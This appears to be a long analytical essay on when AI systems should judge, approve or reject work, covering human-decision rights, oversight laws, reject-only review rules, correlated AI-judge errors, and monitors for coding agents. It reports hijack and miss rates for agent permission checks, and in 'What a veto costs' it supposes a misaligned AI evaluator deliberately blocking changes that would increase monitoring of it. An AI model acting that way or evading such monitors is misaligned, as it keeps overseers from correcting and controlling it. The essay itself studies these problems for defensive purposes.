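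Persuasion is a risky measure of an AI judge, since a confident tone can hide mistakes. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) concludes that even accurate AI judges are undesirable in principle, because an AI that correctly predicted a good judge's ruling would do so from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. This matters if a defendant is entitled to a decision made for legal reasons, as well as to one that legal reasons happen to support.

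Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines four possible justifications for a legal right to a human decision and rejects them all:

- **Accuracy.** The law promises a process with an acceptable error rate, and machines often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks that both can do.
- **Taking part.** Most defendants already take part through a lawyer, and courts restrict those who represent themselves. Huq admits that he has no complete answer to someone who thinks a state is legitimate only if people take part in person.
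- **Being treated as an individual.** An algorithm can take account of the facts of one person's case, and a human judge may rely on generalisations.
- **Effects on society.** Automated decisions may give governments and large companies too much power, but isolated individuals can rarely correct that by demanding a human decision.

Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system that has sound training data and meets common standards of performance. Insisting on human judgment can lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a model that was good at finding defective water pipes and went back to relying on people, who found far fewer.

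However, Huq was writing about tools that predict things such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. He thought machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element because they couldn't make them well. That doesn't tell us whether people would have a right to a human judge if machines could.

The answer may depend on what a verdict is for. A verdict on a benefit claim is meant to get money to the people entitled to it, so a claimant loses little if an accurate AI decides, provided she can challenge the result. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for such a right, modelled on due process.

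A criminal conviction also expresses a community's condemnation of one of its members, and a pardon expresses its mercy. An AI might work out exactly how much condemnation someone deserves and still be unable to condemn them, just as a perfectly worded message from a car's software can't replace an apology from its driver. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) also argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

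A strong reply to this argument is that a community can appoint an AI to speak for it, just as it appoints judges whom the defendant has never met. This reason for keeping judgment with people therefore holds, if at all, only for the few verdicts that condemn, forgive or honour a person, and it is the most doubtful of the four.

Public opinion may not settle the matter, because it can change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people's preference for human decisions may in time give way to demands for decisions by AI. That could affect the law, since according to Shany (2023), lawmakers have relied partly on broad political support to justify new human rights. The claim to a human judge will weaken as people get used to machines if it rests only on what they prefer, but not if it rests on what condemnation is.

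People should be able to give up any right to a human decision. Volokh expects that some businesses would choose AI arbitration to save time and money, long before the public accepted AI courts. Huq suggests that welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might find a machine less humiliating to deal with than an official.

### When someone has to set the standard

Every evaluator applies a standard, and someone has to decide what it is. If an AI wrote the standard, someone told that AI what to aim for. This chain of instructions has to end with a principal, the person or group on whose behalf the others act. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new country where elected legislators write the laws and a state-run model called Judge.AI applies them. The voters and legislators are the principals there, even though no person decides a case.

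The strongest objection is that an AI might set better standards than people do. Voters could tell it to pursue whatever is best for them. That would still be delegation as long as they could withdraw the instruction. If they couldn't, they would have given their power away, and the AI would no longer be their delegate.

So this reason for keeping a judgment with people holds, but almost by definition, and one vague instruction typed years ago would satisfy it. It protects people only if it also requires that they can see how the standard works in practice and can change it. In that form, it applies to every evaluator, from a school's essay marker to the judge in a company's safety tests.

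Keeping control of a standard is harder than writing it, because applying a rule often extends it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which clearly covers cars but less clearly covers a child's bicycle or an electric wheelchair. Whoever decides these cases adds to the rule. Judge.AI can give opinions before anyone acts, so legislators could ask it about wheelchairs in advance. But they can't think of every case, so they would also need to review its rulings regularly and overturn those that extended the law in ways they didn't intend.

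Volokh suggests how this might work for a supreme court. Voters or politicians would choose a panel of human experts, perhaps for 18-year terms, and the panel would choose new AI judges every three years. If the public wanted people to decide the most controversial questions, such as abortion, an all-human council could take those cases and leave the AI about 90% of the work. Volokh also notes that if courts rely on AI judges for long enough, few people may know enough law to evaluate them. The principals would then be unable to use the formal power they still had.

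### What the law already requires

Current law seldom reserves a verdict for people. The clearest exceptions are in the United States, where Huq thinks the right to a jury trial would probably stop a machine from deciding facts about guilt, and Volokh thinks AI judges would generally require a constitutional amendment. Most newer laws instead require some human involvement in the machine's decision.

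| Law | What it covers | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | A right not to be subject to them, with exceptions | Since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems, including many that mark exams or screen job applicants | People who can oversee the system, override it and stop it | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
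| California's SB 947 | Firing and disciplining employees | No decision based solely on AI, and human corroboration if the employer relies mainly on it | From 1 July 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, allows fully automated decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. On its face, the article doesn't apply if a person makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exemption in 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

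Article 14 of the AI Act aims to reduce the risks that remain after a developer's technical safeguards (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026). It was due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it to the dates given in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026). Before he signed it, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office said it would be the first such law in the country (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026).

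National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) reports that when an employer relies "primarily" on an AI system, a person must corroborate the output from the underlying data or from other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews. If the person can't corroborate the output, the employer can't use it. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system and that a person corroborated the output. The law doesn't cover hiring and promotion, which a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered.

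National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives an example, though it puts the start date at 1 January 2027. An AI reads an employee's timecards and reports chronic absenteeism. The reviewer checks the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, so the employer can't fire or discipline her based on that report.

None of these three laws requires a person to make a judgment because of the kind of judgment it is. Article 22 comes closest, but people can waive its protection and governments can legislate exceptions. SB 947 is mostly about mistakes and accountability.

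### Does required human oversight work?

Green collected 41 laws, bills and guidance documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stressed that officials must use their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches have two flaws. People are bad at telling which of an algorithm's outputs to overrule, so their oversight catches few errors. The promise of oversight also makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt.

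One of his examples is a Wisconsin case from 2016, in which Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a computer-generated score for his risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores, as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the safeguard isn't working as the court described.

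AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a newer case, in which Nevada planned to have an AI system read the transcripts and evidence from disputed unemployment claims and draft the rulings, to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee who disagrees with a draft has to revise it, and the state's employment department then investigates the discrepancy, so it is much less trouble to agree and sign. Five minutes is also too short to read most hearing transcripts. The referee would be answerable for a ruling that the AI had largely made. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control", in which people have the responsibility but lack the power to prevent harm.

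Green wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight improves decisions, and to get public approval before it starts. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. If an algorithm violates basic rights or doesn't suit the decision, he thinks the agency shouldn't use it at all, even with a person checking. Gaube and colleagues recommend that some overseers track results over many cases. An analyst doing this could notice that refusals had doubled among people who needed an interpreter, even though a referee with five minutes may miss one wrongful refusal.

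Most of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and similar tools that predate modern chatbots, and he accepts that better design could improve oversight. Even so, his criticism seriously weakens the case for requiring a person's signature as protection against error. It weakens the case for a right to contest decisions less, because the person affected often knows something that the system doesn't. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Green objects that a right to contest leaves the work to people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the time or knowledge to complain.

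His proposal also serves two of the four grounds better than a signature does, because it makes an agency's leaders answer for the system and gives the public a say in the standard. For the few verdicts where someone may have a right to a human judge, a signature or public approval is not enough, and the judge has to hear the case and reach a view before seeing the AI's recommendation.

SB 947 requires the reviewer to look at other evidence, not just sign off. But a manager who begins with an AI's accusation can probably find something in most personnel files to support it. The rule would be stronger if the reviewer had to assess the file before seeing the accusation. Nevada could test whether referees catch planted errors in five minutes, and publish the results before the system drafts any real rulings.

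## Is it safer to let an AI evaluator reject than approve?

Under a reject-only rule, like the one the payments team used in the code review example, an AI evaluator can block an item, but only a person can pass it. This rule is safer than letting the AI approve items if passing a bad item does more harm than blocking a good one and the person catches some of the problems the AI misses. People who approve many items quickly often don't catch those problems.

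Letting an AI evaluator reject work but not approve it is appealing because wrong rejections are easier to notice than wrong approvals. Programmers usually complain when an AI blocks a good change, but a bad change that it approves may go unnoticed until something breaks.

### The numbers

Suppose a company receives 1,000 code changes, of which 50 are bad. Its AI reviewer catches 70% of the bad changes and wrongly blocks 4% of the good ones. Its human reviewer catches 60% of the bad changes and, for simplicity, never blocks a good one. The table shows the results under four rules, assuming the two reviewers' mistakes are independent.

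| Who has to pass a change | Bad changes that get through | Good changes blocked | Changes the person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 20 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The AI | 15 | 38 | 0 |
| Both (the reject-only rule) | 6 | 38 | 927 |
| Either one | 29 | 0 | 73 |

Of 1,000 changes, the AI blocks 35 bad ones and 38 good ones, which leaves 927 for the person to read. Those 927 include 15 bad changes, and the person misses 40% of them, or 6. More than half of the AI's blocks are mistakes because good changes are so much more common than bad ones.

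The last row describes a company that accepts the AI's approvals and asks the person only about blocked changes. The person then wrongly releases 14 of the 35 bad changes that the AI caught. That figure is pessimistic, since a warning from the AI would probably make the person more careful.

If the person misses every bad change that the AI misses, the reject-only rule lets 15 bad changes through, the same as the AI alone, and the person reads 927 changes for no benefit. The value of the person's approval therefore depends on how often they catch bad changes that the AI has missed, which can't be worked out from their overall catch rate of 60%.

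### How well AI reviewers catch bad changes

A 70% catch rate is optimistic for subtle faults. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but stronger tests and a recheck of the labels showed that 55 were wrong.

Opus 5.5, the strongest model, accepted 47% of the wrong changes at its default effort setting, 45% with more effort and 67% with less. At the default setting, it rejected 2 of the 35 correct changes (6%). Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, rejected 20% of the correct changes at medium effort. At Opus's default rates, the company's AI would miss about 24 of the 50 bad changes, and about 9 would get past both reviewers if their mistakes were independent.

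The true rates may be better. For 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the original problem report may not require what the stronger test checks, so accepting some of them may have been right. These changes were also harder than usual to judge, because all of them had already passed one set of tests.

### AI judges often make the same mistakes

Most research on correlated errors compares AI models with each other, and it suggests that a second AI would add little as a replacement for the human approval.

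*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Nine AI judges marked 39 models' answers to hard questions without an answer key, and they gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

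The pattern holds for much newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. But they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

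Even a unanimous panel can be wrong fairly often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they matched that majority 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate but independent judges would have matched it 99.99% of the time. A second opinion from the same model adds even less. When Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 review 20 of the changes again, it gave the same verdict every time.

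Requiring every judge to pass an item still reduces false acceptances. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* tested a panel of three cheap models on 1,000 Olympiad proofs that people had graded, giving each judge a correct solution for comparison. In the table, precision is the share of passed proofs that are good, and recall is the share of good proofs that pass. The counts are calculated from these.

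| Rule for passing a proof | Precision | Recall | Bad proofs passed, of 659 | Good proofs failed, of 341 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three judges pass it | 0.744 | 0.912 | about 107 | about 30 |
| All three judges pass it | 0.855 | 0.777 | about 45 | about 76 |

The unanimous rule also had higher precision on 600 held-out proofs. Neither rule was clearly better overall, so the choice depends on whether it is worse to pass a bad proof or reject a good one. The unanimous rule passed about 45 bad proofs, compared with about 63 for the strictest judge alone. It would have passed only about 3 if the three judges' mistakes had been independent.

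### How much a person's approval adds

People and AI models may miss different things, but that helps only if people look carefully. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code run commands on a programmer's computer and have usually asked permission first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

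Anthropic paid a research company to test 1,053 people on coding work. Partway through, each person saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. The participants stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, stopped 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| The person approved it | 800 | 110 |

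Requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone. People caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so their mistakes overlapped somewhat with auto mode's. The larger problem was that people caught few dangerous commands of any kind.

Anthropic sells the product, and the testers may have been less careful than real users because they weren't risking their own code. But their performance fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. By contrast, Anthropic says users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Some of them may simply want a different plan, but people seem to pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

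Checking an AI's answer can also make people too confident in it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from GPT-4. The participants knew that it was usually but not always right. In one experiment, people researched the answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In another, reading arguments for both possible answers beforehand helped people when GPT-4 was wrong, but didn't improve their accuracy overall.

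Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended on which was stronger, as two tasks from one of the experiments show:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
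| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the human-AI combinations they studied, the person made the final decision and could overrule both the AI's approvals and its rejections. A strict reject-only rule stops people from wrongly releasing what the AI has blocked, so the pair can't pass more bad items than the AI alone. Letting people overrule blocks removes this guarantee.

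A reviewer who sees only what the AI has passed also finds few faults. In the company's case, 15 of the 927 changes are bad, or one in 62. A team can plant known faults among the changes and tell reviewers which they missed. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and found tentative signs that people work better with AI when they learn whether their decisions were right.

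### What a veto costs

An AI that can only reject changes still has power over what gets made. The 4% rate of wrong blocks is an average, so the wrong blocks could fall mostly on one group. Suppose 40 of the 950 good changes come from a team that writes unusual code for blind users, and the AI blocks 20 of them. That team may start writing more conventional code, or give up, while the company's overall figures look fine. A misaligned AI could do this on purpose, such as by holding up changes that would let people monitor it more closely.

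Rejections are sometimes meant to steer the agent. When the reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, denies an action, it gives a reason and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent finds one in more than half of cases. This is useful when the reviewer is right, but a mistaken denial makes the agent change its approach unnecessarily. People therefore need a way to appeal, and audits should sample rejected items as well as approved ones.

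The reject-only rule also saves little human time, because the company's reviewer still reads 927 of 1,000 changes. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers showing that the time spent reviewing each pull request rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

A company with too few reviewers may do better by letting the AI pass clear cases and sending only the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose its reviewers have time to read 300 changes properly. If they skim all 927 and catch 15% of the 15 remaining bad changes, about 13 get through. If 10 of those 15 are among the 300 changes the AI is least sure about, careful reading catches 6 of them, and 9 of the 15 get through.

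Sending an AI's doubtful cases to people works only if its doubts are a good guide to its mistakes. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To raise the reliability of the whole process to 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

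Training weakens the distinction between rejecting and approving even further. In some methods, a judge picks the better of two answers, so rejecting one is the same as approving the other. The model then learns to produce more answers like the chosen one and fewer like the rejected one.

Filtering has a similar effect. Suppose a developer has 100 draft answers, of which 30 admit uncertainty, and an AI evaluator rejects 25 of those 30 as weak. People check the remaining 75 answers and rightly pass them all. But the share that admit uncertainty has fallen from 30% to 7%, so a model trained on them will learn to sound more certain. To catch this, developers have to compare the filtered set with the original one.

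### Products that let the AI approve

Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved away from asking people to approve each action. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams. Auto mode allows safe actions and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

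Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, and a second agent, called Auto-review, decides whether an action may run outside it. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After the 7 denials, the agent found a safer route 4 times and stopped to ask the user 3 times, so the user faced 3 interruptions instead of 720.

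Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that the alternative to an AI evaluator was rarely careful human review. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and OpenAI found users who allowed every command beginning with "python".

Most of the published evidence comes from the companies or from testers they hired. The main exception is *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested an earlier version of auto mode on tasks that left the limits of the user's permission unclear.

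| Product | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Stopped 89% of dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for people | A research company that Anthropic paid |
| Auto mode | 2.4% of flagged sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 6.3% under manual approval | Anthropic, using an AI grader |
| Auto mode | Missed 7% of synthetic attacks, down from 12% before fixes | Apollo Research, in a pilot with Anthropic |
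| Auto mode | None of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded | Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired |
| Auto mode | Missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped in ambiguous tasks | Ji and colleagues, independently |
| Auto-review | Stopped 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by hidden instructions, in synthetic tests | OpenAI |
| Auto-review | 5.83% of hijack attempts succeeded | Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired |

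The 81.0% comes from deliberately difficult cases, and auto mode has changed since. Much of the failure came from file edits, which bypassed the check. The comparison of flagged sessions could also be misleading, because people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

The hijacking result reflects the Claude models more than auto mode, because only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded even with permission checks turned off. OpenAI has also updated Auto-review since the test. The software developer Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

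Auto mode's check never approves sending secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do so must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security or protect against a model that hides its intentions, because it reviews only actions for which the model requests permission to leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Auto-review can approve high-risk actions if the user has clearly authorised them.

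### When the rule is worth its cost

Adding an AI veto to human review is cheap. Assume, as in the earlier cost example, that an AI review costs $0.05, a human review costs $5, and clearing up a wrong block costs $20. For the company's 1,000 changes, the veto costs about $810. It stops 14 bad changes that the human reviewer would have passed, at about $58 each. If the reviewer misses everything the AI misses, it stops only 5, at about $162 each.

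Adding human approval to an AI review costs much more. Having a person read 927 changes costs $4,635. If that person catches 60% of the bad changes the AI missed, each bad change caught costs about $515. If the person catches only 5%, as in Anthropic's test, each costs about $6,200.

A team that already has people reviewing its work should therefore usually let an AI veto it as well, as long as authors can appeal. It should require human approval for everything only when missing a fault would be worse than the extra reading, or when nobody could undo the harm. It also has to give reviewers few enough items to read properly, and plant faults to check that they catch what the AI misses.

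The rule also makes sense only if approving a bad item is worse than rejecting a good one. Wrongly refusing a claim for disability benefits may leave someone without money for food, while wrongly approving one costs the agency a payment it may be able to recover. For these claims, it is safer to let the AI approve but leave refusals to an official.

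## How should the boundary move as models improve?

An AI evaluator should gain authority over one kind of item at a time, based on evidence from that kind of item, and lose it when the evidence goes out of date. A team that only lets an AI veto work today may have good reason to let it approve some of that work next year, but the release of a stronger model isn't enough. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer services, recommends promoting a system based on how it has performed with the authority it already has, regardless of the model's capability.

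### A staged handover

Suppose an energy company's chatbot drafts replies to customers, and staff check each one before it goes out. The company could hand the checking to an AI evaluator in four stages.

| Stage | What the evaluator's verdict does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Nothing, though software records it | Check every reply as before |
| Advice | Appears once a staff member has reached a view | Decide on every reply |
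| Low-risk decisions | Sends out replies about opening hours | Audit a random sample of these and decide on the rest |
| Wider decisions | Also sends out replies about bills | Audit a sample of each kind and decide on anything about cutting off a customer's supply |

The shadow stage, like the observe-only mode in Claude Ship, adds little work when staff already check everything, because each of their decisions also tests the evaluator. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system in which auditors kept reviewing every case, and five errors with the same cause triggered a revision of its rules. In *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a proposal for controlling companies' AI agents, reviewers use this stage to study where the system's decisions differ from existing practice, before the system starts enforcing narrow rules for well-understood actions.

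*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives an example rule for the later stages. People fully review anything critical and anything the AI rates below 0.70 for confidence, spot-check items between 0.70 and 0.85, and sample or skip the rest. Sampling is better than skipping, because skipping would leave the AI's confident mistakes undetected.

The company should also decide in advance when to return work to staff. *From AIOps Pipelines* recommends returning a system to shadow mode when its unsupported actions increase or the data it monitors changes. Audit results can be another trigger. Suppose staff audit 100 of the evaluator's passes a week, and the company accepts one bad reply per 1,000 passes. An evaluator that just meets this standard would produce a miss in the audit about every ten weeks, so a single miss is not a reason to take the work back. Two misses in one week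 would happen by chance about once in 200 weeks, so that is a reasonable threshold.

But this trigger is slow. If bad replies became ten times as common, about four weeks would pass on average before staff found two in one week. A serious complaint should therefore also be enough to return the work to staff.

### How many audits a promotion needs

If a share p of the items an evaluator passes are bad, the chance that n randomly chosen passes are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a share of 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to 5% when:

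n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If auditors check about 3,000 outputs that the AI evaluator accepted and find no bad ones, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 acceptances are bad. When audits find no bad acceptances, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of audits, so 300 audits support a limit of only 1 in 100. If the auditors find one bad acceptance, the team needs about 4,740 audits in total to support the 1 in 1,000 limit, and if they find two, about 6,300.

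Even a good evaluator can fail an audit that requires no misses in 3,000 accepted items. If one in 3,000 of the items it accepts is bad, it has only a 37% chance of passing. The team can plan a larger audit that allows for a miss or two, but it should choose the size beforehand. If it keeps auditing until the results look good, it will promote bad evaluators more often than the 95% confidence level suggests.

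The calculation also assumes that the auditors catch every bad item. If they catch only 60%, 3,000 clean audits support a limit of 1 in 600, and the team needs 5,000 to get back to 1 in 1,000. The team can estimate the catch rate by planting known faults in the sample.

The audit count restarts with each new model version because earlier audits tested a different evaluator. The new version may make fewer mistakes overall and still miss faults that the old one caught.

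A new kind of input restarts the count even if the evaluator stays the same. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are bad and the evaluator passes a tenth of those. Out of 10,000 replies, it passes 10 bad ones, or about 1 in 1,000 of its acceptances. The chatbot then launches in a second language, in which 10% of its replies are bad. The same evaluator now passes 100 bad replies out of 10,000, or about 1 in 90 of its acceptances.

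Chatrath and colleagues follow similar rules in their work on patient-record audits. They used half of their 750 cases to choose how much work to send to people, froze that choice and tested it on the other half. The lower confidence limit had to reach the target, because a measured figure above the target could be luck. They don't count repeated runs on one case as new cases. They run the agent again if the agent, its tools or the kind of case changes, but they can recompute the result from existing records if only the target changes.

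A team can reduce the auditing needed after a restart by running the old and new versions side by side. If the inputs haven't changed, the old audits still give an upper bound on the number of bad items among those both versions pass, so new audits can concentrate on the items only the new version passes.

### When the AI outgrows its examiners

An audit measures an evaluator's errors only if the auditors, or their reference answers, are more reliable than the evaluator. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how this condition can fail. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, which typically take a researcher in the field several hours. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most flags were valid and promised a thorough human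 review.

The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. An error in a problem doesn't always make its reference answer wrong, but some models that lost marks on these problems may have been right.

As an evaluator improves, errors in the reference cause a growing share of its disagreements with the reference. Suppose the reference is wrong on 20 of 1,000 items, and the AI is right on all 20 of those. If the AI is wrong on 200 other items, reference errors cause 20 of the 220 disagreements, or about 1 in 11. If a later AI is wrong on only 10, reference errors cause 20 of the 30 disagreements. A team that counted every disagreement as an AI error would put the later AI's error rate at 3% when it was really 1%.

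When the AI and the reference disagree, a third expert should settle the disagreement without knowing which answer is the AI's. The expert should also check some items on which they agree, because both may have made the same mistake, and rechecking only the disagreements can raise the AI's score but never lower it.

Many disagreements will still be due to AI errors, and experts may not have time to find out which. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reviewed 30 of OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, all in his field, and found that only one of them had a formally verified proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, of the University of Connecticut, found even the list of abstracts overwhelming. There can therefore be too many outputs to review, even for experts skilled enough to judge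 each one.

Where a mechanical check exists, it helps with both problems. Another Epoch AI benchmark consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it uses a proof checker designed to resist cheating instead of an answer key. But AI wrote the formal statements for 18 of them, and these may contain errors, so Epoch is seeking more expert review.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

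Where there is no mechanical check, specialists may still know what an answer is not. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may be sure that the problem isn't the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such partial judgments to estimate an AI's accuracy on questions with K possible answers, each of which belongs to one specialist's field:

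1. For each question, choose a specialist at random and ask whether the answer is the one in their field.
2. If the specialist says yes, the question now has a full answer, which the team can use in the ordinary way.
3. If the specialist says no, record whether the AI had chosen the option that the specialist ruled out.
4. Among the questions in step 3, work out the share of the AI's answers that specialists ruled out.

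The estimate is then:

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share ruled out

This follows because specialists who make no mistakes never rule out a right answer. Since the specialist is chosen at random, each of the K − 1 wrong options is equally likely to be the one ruled out. Specialists therefore catch 1 in every K − 1 wrong answers, so multiplying the share of answers they rule out by K − 1 gives the share that is wrong.

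With four options and 10% of answers ruled out, 3 × 10% = 30% are wrong, so the accuracy is 70%. Yin and colleagues write the formula using the share of answers that survive, as (K − 1) × share surviving − (K − 2), where K is the number of options. This gives the same result, 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Judgments that only rule answers out provide less information than full answers do. To estimate an AI's accuracy with the same precision, a team needs about 3.9 times as many of these partial judgments as full answers if the AI is 70% accurate on four-option questions. If it is 20% accurate on 16-option questions, the team needs 71 times as many.

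Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers, using small OpenAI models. On medical licensing questions, the estimates from three samples of 300 partial judgments averaged 92.7%, the same as the model's accuracy on the full set. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the estimates averaged 77.0%, close to the true 78.0%, but varied widely between samples. Combining partial judgments with some full answers gave steadier results. They also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents it found beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

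The researchers simulated the specialists by generating their replies from the known answers, so the specialists never made a mistake. If specialists instead failed to recognise 10% of the cases in their field, an AI that is 70% accurate on four-option questions would appear to be about 64% accurate, because the specialists would rule out some of its right answers.

The method also needs questions with a fixed list of options and specialists whose fields don't overlap. It estimates how often an AI is right overall, so it can help people decide how much authority to give the AI, but it can't show whether a particular patient's diagnosis is correct.

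### Sending uncertain items to people

Once an evaluator has some authority, a team can have it decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labelled items to set the dividing line. If the judge is too uncertain about an item, it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it flags the item for a person instead of giving a verdict. With high confidence, the method keeps the error rate among the judge's verdicts below a limit the user chooses. *SCOPE* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for choosing the better of two answers.

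These guarantees cover only the average error rate on items like the labelled ones, so they no longer hold when a new kind of input appears. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* didn't include human reviewers in its tests, so the results don't show how well people would handle the flagged items.

Some AI systems also report their uncertainty too coarsely to give much choice about where to set a cutoff. When Chatrath and colleagues asked for confidence as a percentage across 750 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 5 different values, while GPT-5.4 mini used 36.

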